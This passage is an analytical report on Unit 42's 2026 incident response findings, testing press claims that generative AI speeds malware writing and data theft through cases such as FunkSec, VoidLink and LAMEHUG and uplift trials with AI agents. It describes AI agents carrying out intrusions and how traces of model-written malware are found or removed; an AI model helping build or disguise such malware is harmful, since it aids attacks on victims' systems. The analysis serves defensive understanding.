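# Palo Alto Networks' 2026 claim that generative AI speeds up malware creation and data theft

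## What Palo Alto Networks reported and how the news retold it

Palo Alto Networks is a cybersecurity company based in Santa Clara, California. It sells firewalls and other products that protect networks, cloud services and user accounts to more than 70,000 customers. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported revenue of $11.48 billion for the fiscal year that ended in July 2026. Unit 42 is the company's threat intelligence and incident response arm. Its staff study attackers and their methods, and organisations call them in for attacks that their own security teams can't handle.

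Unit 42 publishes an annual report on the break-ins it has investigated. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), published on 17 February, led to a claim in the technology press that generative AI makes malware faster to write and more complex, and has helped cut the time intruders need to steal data from about five hours to 72 minutes. Some of that claim comes from the report and some from the accompanying press release. Neither supports the part about more complex malware, which seems to have started with the news story.

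Malware is software made to harm a computer system or give an intruder control of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware in the term. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text, including working program code. Language models are the most relevant form of generative AI here because malware is code.

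### How an intrusion runs

Incident response means finding out what an intruder has done, cutting off the intruder's access and restoring the victim's operations. NIST's current guidance (2025) treats it as part of general cybersecurity risk management, aimed at reducing the number and impact of incidents. Outside responders tend to arrive late. Every case in the 2026 report had already progressed far enough that the client's security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, asked for help.

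An intrusion begins with initial access, when an intruder first gets into a victim's systems. The two most common ways in among Unit 42's cases were phishing (a deceptive message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a file) and software flaws, at 22% each. The intruder then looks around, collects passwords or access tokens (digital keys that let a program or session into an account without a password), and uses them to gain wider privileges and reach other machines or cloud services. In the next step, exfiltration, the intruder copies data out of the victim's systems to a place the intruder controls. The 72-minute figure is a time to exfiltration, measured from the initial compromise to confirmed data theft.

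The attackers then demand money. Traditionally they use ransomware, malware that encrypts the victim's files, and offer to sell back the key. In 2025, 78% of extortion cases involved encryption, down from 92% the year before. Data theft occurred in 57% of cases, and harassment of staff, customers or partners in 10%. The median opening demand was $1.5 million, and the median payment among victims who paid was $500,000.

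A case at a global medical technology firm shows the whole sequence. Manipulated search results led an administrator to a fake site offering a malicious version of an administrative tool. The link was then shared with a domain administrator, who controlled accounts and machines across the whole network, during a call on the firm's internal messaging system, and the compromised software ran. The attacker used this access to deploy ransomware across key systems and copy data out, and demanded a ransom. Manufacturing, distribution, shipping and order processing were disrupted for an extended period while the firm restored its systems. Malware played a large part in the attack, but Unit 42 does not mention any use of AI.

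Other intrusions need far less malware, or none. Many of the attackers in the report logged in with stolen credentials, and in several of the 2025 extortion attempts the victims never lost access to their files. But the claim in the news combines malware and data theft as if one implied the other.

### The sample and its limits

Unit 42 drew on more than 750 cases it handled between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025, though the report's introduction dates them only to 2025. The clients ranged from organisations with fewer than 50 staff to corporations and government bodies with more than 100,000. Their headquarters were in more than 50 countries, with about 65% in the United States. Unit 42 also used its own threat research, which relies on signals from the company's products and on the websites where criminals post stolen data.

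The report derives four trends from this material. The first is that AI has become a "force multiplier" for attackers. The second is that weaknesses in identity (the accounts, passwords, tokens and permissions that tie people and programs to systems) played a material part in almost 90% of investigations. The third concerns the software supply chain, where attackers increasingly exploit the trusted connections between a company and its suppliers, above all in SaaS (software as a service, meaning applications that the supplier runs and customers use over the internet). The fourth is that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Iran have turned to fake job applicants and to deeper, quieter compromises of core infrastructure.

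AI is the first trend listed, but the report is not quite consistent about how far attackers have adopted it. Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42's consulting and threat intelligence work, writes in the introduction that attackers are "still early" in adopting AI, though the impact is already visible. A few pages later, Unit 42 writes that in 2025 attackers moved "from experimentation to routine operational use". Both can be true, since a criminal group may use a tool every day while still learning what it is good for, but a journalist could find support for either message. Unit 42 also concedes that much of the activity takes place on the attackers' own machines, where it cannot observe it directly. The report gives many percentages, but not the share of cases in which intruders used AI.

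According to the methodology section, Unit 42's work has shifted towards larger organisations with more mature security, so changes from one year to the next may reflect different clients as much as different attackers. The previous edition, Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), drew on more than 500 cases in 38 countries from October 2023 to December 2024, with about 80% of the victims in the United States. The two editions describe rather different groups of victims, and both cover the last three months of 2024.

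The second limit probably matters more for a question about AI. Unit 42 chose to emphasise cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant working from smaller segments of the data. In one case, someone who had stolen data but had no plan for extorting the victim got a language model to write one, then recorded the threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script off a screen. Such cases are good evidence that something happens, but poor evidence of how often.

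Unit 42 also corrected some of its figures for two software flaws that were overrepresented because the company had offered to help customers check whether they were affected. As with any firm's data of this kind, the sample includes only victims who noticed an intrusion and called the firm, so it leaves out attacks that failed early or that nobody discovered.

The company also has a commercial interest in its claims about AI. On the day the report came out, Palo Alto Networks (2026) published quarterly results in which its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that AI was accelerating customers' move to the company's combined platform. In September he called advances in AI "durable tailwinds" for its growth. In its press release on the report, the company recommends that defenders adopt a unified platform. This commercial interest does not make the case data wrong, and Unit 42's responders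 see details of intrusions that few outsiders can examine. But it is a reason to trust the company's counts more than its statements about causes.

### From the report to the headline

Palo Alto Networks announced the report in a press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), and in a blog post the same day, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). The claim about malware appears in TechRadar's news story *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex*. The story's closing quotation comes from the blog post, and one of its numbers appears in the press release but not in the report, so its writer evidently worked at least partly from the company's publicity. The table compares the three accounts.

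| Subject | Unit 42's report | Palo Alto Networks' press release | TechRadar's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | A force multiplier; attackers "still early" in adopting it | In use throughout the attack, with a fourfold gain in speed | Faster and more complex malware |
| The 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of intrusions, against 285 minutes in 2024 | "The fastest attacks" | Attackers in general, against about five hours in the "pre-AI era" |
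| Complexity | 87% of intrusions on two or more attack surfaces; at most eight | The same 87%; up to ten "fronts" | The same 87%; attack surfaces in "double digits" |
| Malware written with AI | A few individual cases | No mention | The headline |
| 65% of initial access | Identity-based techniques, about half of them social engineering | Identity-based techniques | Social engineering |
| 23% of cases | Data from SaaS applications was relevant | Attacks involving third-party SaaS applications | Supply chain attacks |

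Unit 42 reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. The chapter that presents this measurement gives no cause for the change. Unit 42 makes the link to AI earlier, under the first trend, where it recalls its own simulated AI-assisted attack and writes that data from real cases "reflects this acceleration". The press release states the link more strongly. Its opening paragraph says that adversaries' use of AI has made attacks four times as fast (285 divided by 72 is just under four), and only further down does it credit AI and "advanced automation" jointly. TechRadar's summary mentions only AI, which it says "reduces" the time from five hours to 72 minutes.

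The press release and the blog post both specify that the 72-minute figure applies to the fastest cases. TechRadar and other outlets dropped this second qualification, including some that were otherwise careful. ITPro's *Vast majority of breaches enabled by preventable gaps, identity weaknesses* led with the finding that over 90% of incidents involved misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage, and it gave the sample period correctly. But it also reported that attackers had cut the time from 4.8 hours to 72 minutes, as if this held for attackers in general. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* made a further error by presenting 72 minutes as the time it takes to breach a system. The figure is the time from breach to data theft, and only in the fastest quarter of cases; the median was two days.

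TechRadar's "pre-AI era" is harder to excuse, because it refers to 2024, well after language models had come into general use. Unit 42 had already written about attackers using them that year. The 2025 edition of its report listed AI-assisted attacks among five main trends and named generative AI, along with automation and rented ransomware, as a reason attacks were getting faster. Unit 42 called the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary" at the time, but also said generative AI was already transforming what attackers could do. The comparison between 285 and 72 minutes is therefore between two years in which attackers had AI. If AI explains the difference, it must be because attackers used more of it in 2025, had better models, or used them more effectively. A before-and-after test would need figures from a time when no attacker had such tools, instead of the five-hour figure from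 2024.

Two smaller errors in the story follow the same pattern of reducing a broad category to its most familiar part. Unit 42 attributes 65% of initial access to identity-based techniques: 33% to social engineering (phishing and other ways of manipulating people), 21% to stolen credentials and brute-force password guessing, and 11% to insiders and badly configured permissions. In one of the errors, TechRadar attributed the whole 65% to social engineering, roughly doubling its share.

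The description of the 23% figure changed a little at each stage. In the report, it is the share of cases in which data from SaaS applications was relevant to the investigation, which does not necessarily mean that anyone attacked through a supplier. The press release described these cases as attacks involving third-party SaaS applications, and the blog post described them as incidents in which attackers "leveraged" such applications. The news story called them supply chain attacks and said they made up almost a quarter of all attacks.

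### What the complexity finding counts

The claim that malware has become more complex has the least support. The press release never mentions malware and doesn't use the term "generative AI". The blog post comes closer, saying that Unit 42 has seen AI used in reconnaissance, phishing, scripting and running operations, but it doesn't say how complex the resulting code is. Both texts contain a highlight titled "Attack complexity is growing", with the figure of 87% beneath it.

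That figure counts attack surfaces, by which Unit 42 means layers of an organisation that an intruder can attack. The report distinguishes nine, and the previous edition used the same nine but called them "fronts", so readers can compare the two years.

| Attack surface | Share of cases, 2025 edition | Share of cases, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 63% | 89% |
| Endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices) | 72% | 61% |
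| Network | 58% | 50% |
| Human | 65% | 45% |
| Email | 28% | 27% |
| Application | 21% | 26% |
| Cloud | 27% | 20% |
| Security operations | 14% | 10% |
| Database | 1% | 1% |

The share of intrusions that touched two or more surfaces rose from 84% in the previous edition to 87% in the 2026 edition, which is the increase behind the word "growing". But the share that touched three or more fell from 70% to 67%. The 2026 edition also gives 43% for four or more, a figure the previous edition didn't include. With samples of roughly 500 and 750 cases, chance alone could produce a three-point shift in either direction, and the clientele also changed between editions.

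The table counts each intrusion once for every surface it touched, so the sum of a column gives the average number of surfaces per intrusion. That average fell from about 3.5 (349%) in the older column to about 3.3 (329%) in the newer one, so by this measure intrusions became slightly narrower. The main exception was identity, which rose 26 points while six of the other eight surfaces declined. The published figures don't show whether attackers really shifted that far towards accounts and passwords or Unit 42 began to classify more cases under identity. Either way, they offer little evidence of a general growth in complexity.

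We could not have learned anything about malware even from a clear rise. An attacker might use a deceptive email to get an employee to type a password into a fake login page, then use that password. That intrusion involves three of the nine surfaces (human, email and identity) but no malicious code on the victim's machines. Intricate malware that never leaves one laptop might count for only one surface. Unit 42 does describe some elaborate malware, such as BRICKSTORM, which hides its communications inside ordinary encrypted web sessions. But it discusses BRICKSTORM as a tool for Chinese espionage and does not connect it with AI, and the report never measures whether malware in general has grown more complex.

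The ten "fronts" in the press release look like a mistake. According to the report, intruders were active on at most eight attack surfaces in a single case, the same maximum as the year before, and its classification has only nine surfaces. The report gives ten as the maximum number of evidence sources, such as logs from different systems, that investigators had to consult to reconstruct the most complicated cases. It also gives the same figure, 87%, for the share of incidents that required two or more evidence sources as it does for attack surfaces. Somebody drafting the release could easily have combined the 87% for attack surfaces with the maximum for evidence sources. TechRadar then repeated the error, describing attack surfaces "in double digits".

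How "attack complexity" became malware complexity is unclear. The writer most likely read two neighbouring highlights in the publicity, one on AI and speed and one on complexity, as a single finding, and added malware as the thing AI was making faster and more complex. The report contains no measurement to support the claim about complexity.

That leaves two claims that evidence could support or undermine. One is that AI speeds up the writing of malware, for which Unit 42 offers a handful of cases. The other is that AI speeds up the theft of data, for which it offers the 72-minute figure. They need separate tests because either could be true without the other. An attacker who writes malware in an afternoon instead of a week has usually saved that time before the intrusion starts, which is when the measurement of exfiltration time begins. An intruder with a stolen password might get data out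 faster by using a language model to help find the valuable files, without any malware.

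## Whether AI speeds up the writing of malware

"AI malware" can mean three kinds of program. AI-assisted malware is malware whose code was partly or wholly written by a language model. Model-calling malware queries a language model while it runs. AI-themed malware is ordinary malware that uses the name or look of an AI product as bait. Only AI-assisted malware is relevant to how fast attackers can write code, but published counts often combine all three.

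FunkSec, a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, is the best-known early case of AI-assisted malware. According to *FunkSec* (2025) by Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, the group's public scripts contain long comments in perfect English, though its members write very basic English elsewhere. The group also released a chatbot for malicious use and credited AI tools in some of its posts about the ransomware.

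LAMEHUG is the standard example of malware that calls a language model as it runs. Ukraine's computer emergency response team found it in July 2025 in phishing emails to government officials. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' tools and techniques, attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, the victim sees what looks like an image generator while the program sends a request in the background to a language model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The model returns commands for collecting information about the system, copying documents into one folder and sending them out. Most malware carries such commands in its own code, but LAMEHUG requests them each time. This difference is not evidence of how its developers wrote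 it or how long they took.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives examples of AI-themed malware, including cryptocurrency miners that simply had "ChatGPT" in their filename. Unit 42 also describes Recipe Lister, a fake recipe-finding application with a backdoor (a hidden way for an intruder to control the machine), as a "trojanized AI application". The label is odd because Unit 42 doesn't explain how the application involved AI. The file turned up at more than 50 organisations, more than any other file in the study.

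### How investigators recognise a model's code

Investigators rarely get to read an attacker's conversation with a model, so they look for traces of AI use in the code. The security company Arctic Wolf lists the common ones: comments that read like a tutorial, numbered task lists, document-style headings, emojis, and source citations that a model inserted after a web search. It wrote detection rules for these and other traces and ran them on several malware repositories, where 22,331 files matched between February 2025 and February 2026.

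Comments are notes in source code that the computer ignores. Most malware authors don't bother with them, so thorough comments can suggest that AI wrote the code. But a person may have written the code and asked a model to explain or tidy it. FunkSec may have done this, since Check Point thinks the group gave its ransomware source code to an AI tool and posted the output. People also copy code from tutorials and well-documented open-source projects. Compiling source code into machine code normally removes comments, even if AI wrote them, so they help with scripts and hardly at all with compiled programs. The 92 files that Arctic Wolf's analysts chose to examine by hand were all scripts.

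Emojis are even weaker evidence that AI wrote the code. A single rule, which looks for emojis in Windows batch scripts, accounts for 30% of Arctic Wolf's matches. Models often use emojis, but so do many of the young hobbyists who write batch scripts.

Templated variants are near-copies of one script, each adjusted for a different target or task. A model can produce them easily, but so can find-and-replace, and criminals were selling kits that generate malware variants long before language models could program. Fallback logic is code that tries another method when the preferred one fails. Models often add it unprompted, but an experienced administrator would also add it to any script that has to run on hundreds of differently configured machines.

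Leftover working files are much better evidence because they record how someone produced the code. They include development plans, instructions to the model, and the model's notes explaining its work to the user. These files can still mislead. Check Point now thinks one person wrote VoidLink, a malware framework it analysed in January 2026, although the framework came with planning documents for three separate teams, which suggested a well-funded organisation. It also thinks a model invented the teams.

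Fragments that only one AI product leaves behind are also hard to attribute to anything else. More than half of the files in a subset that Arctic Wolf's analysts reviewed by hand had names beginning with "deepseek_", after the Chinese company whose R1 model came out in January 2025. Some files still had DeepSeek's citation markers in the middle of executable code. The model almost certainly produced some of the text in these files, though not necessarily all of it.

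Anyone who knows about these traces can delete them in seconds. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI's part in malware is often invisible in the finished product. Any count of AI-assisted malware therefore misses an unknown number of files that models wrote, probably including the work of the most careful attackers. It also wrongly includes some files that people wrote.

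### The scripts in Unit 42's annual report

In the annual report, Unit 42 attributes two cases of malicious code to a model based on the code's style. One is Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from victim to victim) that spread in September 2025 through npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get packages of code. The worm searched infected machines for passwords and access tokens and published them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. If it found an npm token, it logged in as the victim and added itself to the other packages the victim maintained.

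In the annual report, Unit 42 writes that it "assessed" that the attackers had used a language model to generate malicious scripts. Unit 42 (2025) was more cautious in its original analysis, where it had "moderate confidence" that a model had helped with one shell script, because the script contained comments and emojis. The annual report leaves out the level of confidence and the reason for it, and refers to several scripts instead of one.

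Even if the assessment is right, it explains little about Shai-Hulud's speed. The worm spread quickly because it published itself automatically, which doesn't require a language model. A new version in November ran before a package had finished installing instead of afterwards, which widened its reach, and the attackers soon had more than 25,000 repositories across about 350 users. By May 2026, Unit 42 was also seeing copycats, and copying an existing worm is even faster than generating one with a model.

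The other case comes from a ransomware investigation. Unit 42 recovered scripts that spread the ransomware, moved the attack from machine to machine and disabled security software. The scripts had unusually thorough comments, templated variants and fallback logic, which Unit 42 calls "consistent with" AI-assisted development. That wording is fair, but all three features are also consistent with a careful human programmer. Unit 42 adds that the scripts ran across hundreds of systems with machine-like execution, but deployment scripts written by people are also designed to run the same steps on many systems. Unit 42 also says the scripts cut the time such an attack usually takes to prepare, but doesn't estimate by how much.

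The report's best evidence that a model wrote attack code comes from an insider case that gets less attention. Investigators examined how the company's own AI assistant had been used, so they didn't have to infer its role from the style of the code's comments. They found that an insider had used it to research internal systems, generate a custom denial-of-service script (which overloads a system until it stops working) and fix errors. Unit 42 concludes that the insider probably could not have attacked those systems as effectively without the assistant. This is evidence that AI gives people abilities they lack, which is different from helping them do the same job faster, although it saves a lot of time for someone who would otherwise have had to learn programming first.

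### What FunkSec and VoidLink show about speed

Unit 42's August study has a more specific claim about pace. Seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware turned up on customers' machines, all compiled between 1 and 6 January 2025, and Unit 42 thinks seven builds in six days suggests help from a model. (Its own list of samples contains eight FunkSec files, and the study's total of twelve samples only works with eight.)

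But one person without AI could easily have produced seven or eight versions in a week. A build is just the result of running a compiler, which a programmer may do dozens of times a day. Unit 42 itself notes that the variants share one codebase and use similar techniques. Their internal project names changed from "Dev" to "Funksec", "Darkzone" and "Darkfunk", which looks like one person adjusting and rebranding the same program. The work had also begun before 1 January. Check Point found that part of the source code had been on VirusTotal, a public site that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, since 15 December. That code could already encrypt a drive and leave a ransom note.

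The quality of FunkSec's code is better evidence of AI help than the number of versions released that week, because it suggests an inexperienced author. Check Point found that the program repeatedly calls the same functions for no reason. The routine that encrypts all the files in a folder appears in five places, and the one that switches off security features runs twice in a row. Check Point attributes the program to an inexperienced author in Algeria. One of the group's main promoters had asked on a criminal forum what hackers do with leaked data. Such people might have struggled to write working ransomware in Rust, a fairly demanding programming language, without a model's help.

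VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux systems, is a much stronger case. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes its separate modules for exploring cloud services and for hiding deep in the operating system. Check Point's analysts first took the framework for the work of an advanced group, but then found that the developer had left a server folder open to the internet, containing the source code, test reports and planning documents.

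The files show that in late November 2025 the developer gave some general guidelines and a small existing codebase to TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant built into a programming environment. The model first planned the project, producing an architecture, detailed coding rules and a schedule for three imaginary teams, divided into sprints (short blocks of work that each end with something that runs). The developer then had the model write the code one sprint at a time and test it. Check Point found that the finished code followed the rules very closely. Its analysts also gave the same documents to a model, and the resulting code resembled VoidLink in structure and content.

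The oldest planning document dates from 27 November, and a test report from 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Nobody can type the over 12,000 lines a day this would take, so the developer must have used either a model or a great deal of copied code. Check Point found that the developer supplied only a minimal codebase, which the model completely rewrote, so copying by hand probably accounts for little of the program.

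The time the developer saved is harder to determine. The plan is a poor baseline for judging the one week of development, because a model wrote it for teams that didn't exist, and Check Point describes it as 20 weeks in one place and 30 in another. Nobody has measured how long real programmers would have needed. Line counts can also overstate the work done, since models tend to write more code than a job requires. Still, Check Point's analysts know what malware of this kind normally takes, and they compare the result with the output of several professional teams. The saving would be large even if that comparison were off by a factor of five.

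VoidLink is a single case, and it was discovered because its developer was careless. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) notes that most people who discuss AI on criminal forums use it in fairly unsophisticated ways, and that more capable developers leave far fewer traces there. There may therefore be many similar cases or hardly any. VoidLink also can't explain the faster thefts in Unit 42's annual report, which covers cases up to the end of September 2025, two months before VoidLink existed.

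### Experiments with and without AI

An experiment could settle whether AI speeds up malware writing by giving similar people the same task with and without a model, but researchers rarely ask volunteers to write malware. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) comes closest in subject. The researchers collected real malicious scripts for PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, described in plain language what each one did, and had models write new scripts from the descriptions. They ran the new scripts in an isolated environment and concluded that models are effective at such tasks. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show how many hours an attacker would save.

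The best experiment on people covers hacking in general, not just writing malware. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks that involved breaking into systems and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

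Most of the differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance. The speed comparison includes only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, the true gain in speed is larger than these figures suggest. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

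RAND's researchers superseded their earlier result within a month of publishing it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), they gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading the result of each action before choosing the next). With models available in April 2026 and only simple instructions, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants in the earlier study had eight hours and a chatbot to help them, and mostly failed at the harder challenges.

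Some of this gain came from better models and some from removing the person from the process. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest, who had an AI assistant, with autonomous agents given the same 17 new challenges. The participants often held the models back with vague requests and missing context. The best agent would have come second in the contest, at a cost of $96.32, and advanced agents needed about a fifth of the humans' running time. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

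Studies differ on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. RAND's trial found weak evidence that novices do. *Decompiling the Synergy*, an experiment in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), also favours novices. Its 24 novices improved by 98% with a language model and came close to the level of the 24 experts. Results from a contest on the training platform Hack The Box suggest that experts gain more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. But according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the large gains went to experienced teams, while less-skilled ones did worse. Teams chose their own group, so the AI teams may have been better to begin with. Experienced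 teams may also have gained more because setting up an agent and noticing when it has gone wrong takes more skill than asking a chatbot to explain something.

None of these experiments timed people writing malware. They are most useful here for showing when AI's help became large. The chatbots in RAND's trial were about as good as anything attackers could have used during the period of the annual report, and they gave ordinary users little measurable help with a complete attack. Skilled attackers may have got more out of the same models by using agents, which already existed in 2025. By the spring of 2026 the help was clearly large, but the challenges had become too easy to measure its size.

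### How much AI malware reaches its targets

Faster malware writing matters to defenders only if the malware reaches them. Unit 42's August study is the most direct attempt to find out how often it does. For the study, Sara McBroom collected 405 different files from the company's analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. She deliberately used broad criteria and included any sample in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding. She then searched for these files in data from customers' systems.

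Twelve of the 405, or 3%, had appeared on endpoints that ran Cortex XDR, the company's protection software for laptops and servers. Between 15 and 20 were among the files that customers' firewalls and endpoints sent in for analysis. McBroom puts the share that exists only in repositories and test environments at about 97%, though counting the 15 to 20 files would lower it to about 95 or 96%.

Many of the files that never reached a customer could not have hurt anyone. Some directed ransom payments to a well-known Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Others targeted only the machine they ran on, or kept detailed logs that a real attacker would switch off. Security teams had uploaded some of the rest to test whether their defences would catch them, often several times within a short period and during office hours. A third group was ordinary malware with an AI company's name on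 it.

The twelve files that did reach customers belong to five families, and their links to AI vary a great deal.

| Family | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research teams think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister | 1 | Posed as what Unit 42 calls an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor, in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 mentions AI-written delivery code in general, but no trace of it in this file |
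| Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data | 1 | Came at the end of an infection chain that used AI |
| A malicious Windows library | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

FunkSec is the only case with stated evidence that a model wrote the malware itself. By that standard, the AI-assisted malware on customers' machines was one amateur's ransomware in several versions. The company's products detected all twelve files with the same methods they use on any other malware, such as running a file in isolation and watching what it does.

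The study is useful, but it supports less than its title suggests. It covers the state of AI malware in "August 2026", but its endpoint data run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old when it came out. The data end before the discovery of LAMEHUG, the Shai-Hulud worm and VoidLink. They also cover only a few months of the period when, according to Unit 42's own annual report, attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely.

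The 3% is the share of a collection of AI-related files that reached customers, not the share of customers' malware that involved AI. The collection includes research projects and files whose only link to AI is their name, which lower the percentage. It leaves out malware that a model wrote without leaving traces. McBroom doesn't give the same figure for conventional malware, and 3% might be normal, since any one company's customers probably encounter only a small part of everything on VirusTotal. The 3% also counts different files rather than attacks, and a single file, Recipe Lister, set off more than 9,600 alerts.

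Palo Alto Networks is also assessing its own products when it reports that they caught everything. It can count only the files that its products or analysts recognised. All eight FunkSec files were on a list of file fingerprints that Check Point published on 10 January 2025, so detecting them after that date is a poor test of how the products handle unfamiliar code. When FunkSec advertised one of the versions, only three antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged it.

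By contrast, Arctic Wolf concludes from a larger collection that AI-assisted development has become a routine part of attackers' work. This conclusion is about how widely attackers use AI, not whether it speeds up their work. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its 22,331 files to known groups or targeted attacks, and it found files in repositories, where Unit 42 found nearly all of its samples. The monthly totals jumped from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf connects with the release of DeepSeek R1, and then moved between about 1,300 and 2,500 with no clear trend. The data begin after the release, so there is no earlier baseline.

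When the files were collected, signature-based antivirus software, which looks for known patterns, detected nothing in 39% of them. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign of evasion or new code, but some of the files may not have been malicious, since an emoji in certain kinds of script was enough to match a rule. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, its products blocked most of the samples before they could run, though this is again a company's assessment of its own products.

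### Whether the malware is more complex

The news story also called the new malware more complex. That could mean that it does things earlier malware could not, that it has more parts, or that less capable people can now build elaborate malware. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

The malware shows very little sign of new abilities. FunkSec switches off Windows security features, deletes backup copies and encrypts files, as ransomware did for years before anyone used a model to write it. Arctic Wolf describes its findings as "less a story about breakthrough malware innovation" than one about wider and faster access to malware development. Many of its samples don't fully work as intended. One program, named after DeepSeek and described as a rootkit (malware that hides deep inside a system), can spread and mine cryptocurrency but can't hide, because its hiding code has bugs.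 Several others crash at once because they try to load a well-known password-stealing program as if it were a Python library.

Malware that calls a model while it runs comes closest to an exception. LAMEHUG can't do its job without a model's responses, which contradicts Unit 42's statement that AI in malware "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." Such a program could in principle choose different commands for each victim, leaving defenders no fixed list to search for, but LAMEHUG asked for routine commands that its developers could have written into the program in an afternoon. It also has to contact an outside service, which gives defenders another sign to look for. Google knew of no malware before LAMEHUG that queried a model in a live operation. The Record's *New malware uses AI to adapt* describes another program Google studied, PROMPTFLUX, which asks a model to rewrite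 its source code to avoid detection. That would be a more significant step, but PROMPTFLUX still seemed to be in testing and could not compromise a victim's systems. About 8% of Arctic Wolf's files had code for calling a model, mostly for simple jobs such as making up names or writing messages.

The word "complex" is defensible in the sense of having many parts, but it rests on a single well-documented case, VoidLink. VoidLink's techniques for hiding in the Linux kernel and exploring cloud services already existed, and Check Point does not identify any as new. The novelty is that one person apparently assembled them in a week. That person seems to have known a lot about security already, so VoidLink doesn't show that less capable people can now build something elaborate. Arctic Wolf does provide evidence of that. It finds that novices can now produce trial code with advanced features such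 as ways to evade defences, though some of Arctic Wolf's samples don't work.

Porat and Fakterman (2026), in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*, described a campaign that came to light in October 2026. Unit 42 had observed the attacks between October 2025 and April 2026, after the periods covered by the cases in its annual report and the endpoint data in its August study, so they allow a later check. According to The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026), the intruders tried to copy databases and government mailboxes, and used scripts that a model had probably written. The evidence of AI authorship is better than for Shai-Hulud, because several scripts contained conversational, step-by-step notes explaining the code to the person who had asked for it. Either somebody pasted a model's answer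 without cleaning it up, or an AI agent put the scripts in place.

This was a live espionage operation against governments, so by the winter of 2025 AI-assisted malware had moved beyond demonstrations and amateurs. What the malware did had changed less. The suspected AI-written scripts kept access open, surveyed systems and copied data out. The most elaborate tool in the campaign was SysGoRAT, a custom remote access program for Windows and Linux, and The Hacker News doesn't mention any sign that a model wrote it. It runs commands, takes screenshots, transfers files and relays network traffic, all of which remote access malware has done for decades. The intruders also planted false clues to make the attack look like an authorised security test, which shows that attackers can fake the traces investigators rely on.

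Neither account gives the time the intruders saved. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes campaigns in which AI agents carried out parts of the intrusion themselves, using standard tools.

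## What the 72-minute figure measures

Unit 42's evidence that data theft has become faster is one statistic, which fell from 285 to 72 minutes. The thefts behind it took anywhere from less than an hour to many days, and the statistic describes a single point in that range.

### When the clock starts and stops

Unit 42 defines time to exfiltration as the time between initial compromise and confirmed data theft. The Palo Alto Networks press release uses "initial access" as the starting point, which normally means the same moment. The measure excludes anything the attacker did earlier. In one case from the 2025 edition, attackers spent months guessing passwords for a VPN (a virtual private network, which staff use to reach internal systems from outside). By this definition, the measured time began only when a guess worked.

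Investigators can't always fix the starting point to the minute. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Incident Response Report 2024* (2024) describes a Black Basta ransomware attack in which the intruders got in half an hour after a phishing email. Half an hour makes no difference to a theft that takes a week, but it is over 40% of 72 minutes. The starting point is even harder to fix when intruders buy access from a broker who broke in earlier, because the published definition doesn't specify whether timing starts with the broker or the buyer. An investigator who finds only the buyer's login will record a much faster theft than one who counts from the broker's break-in.

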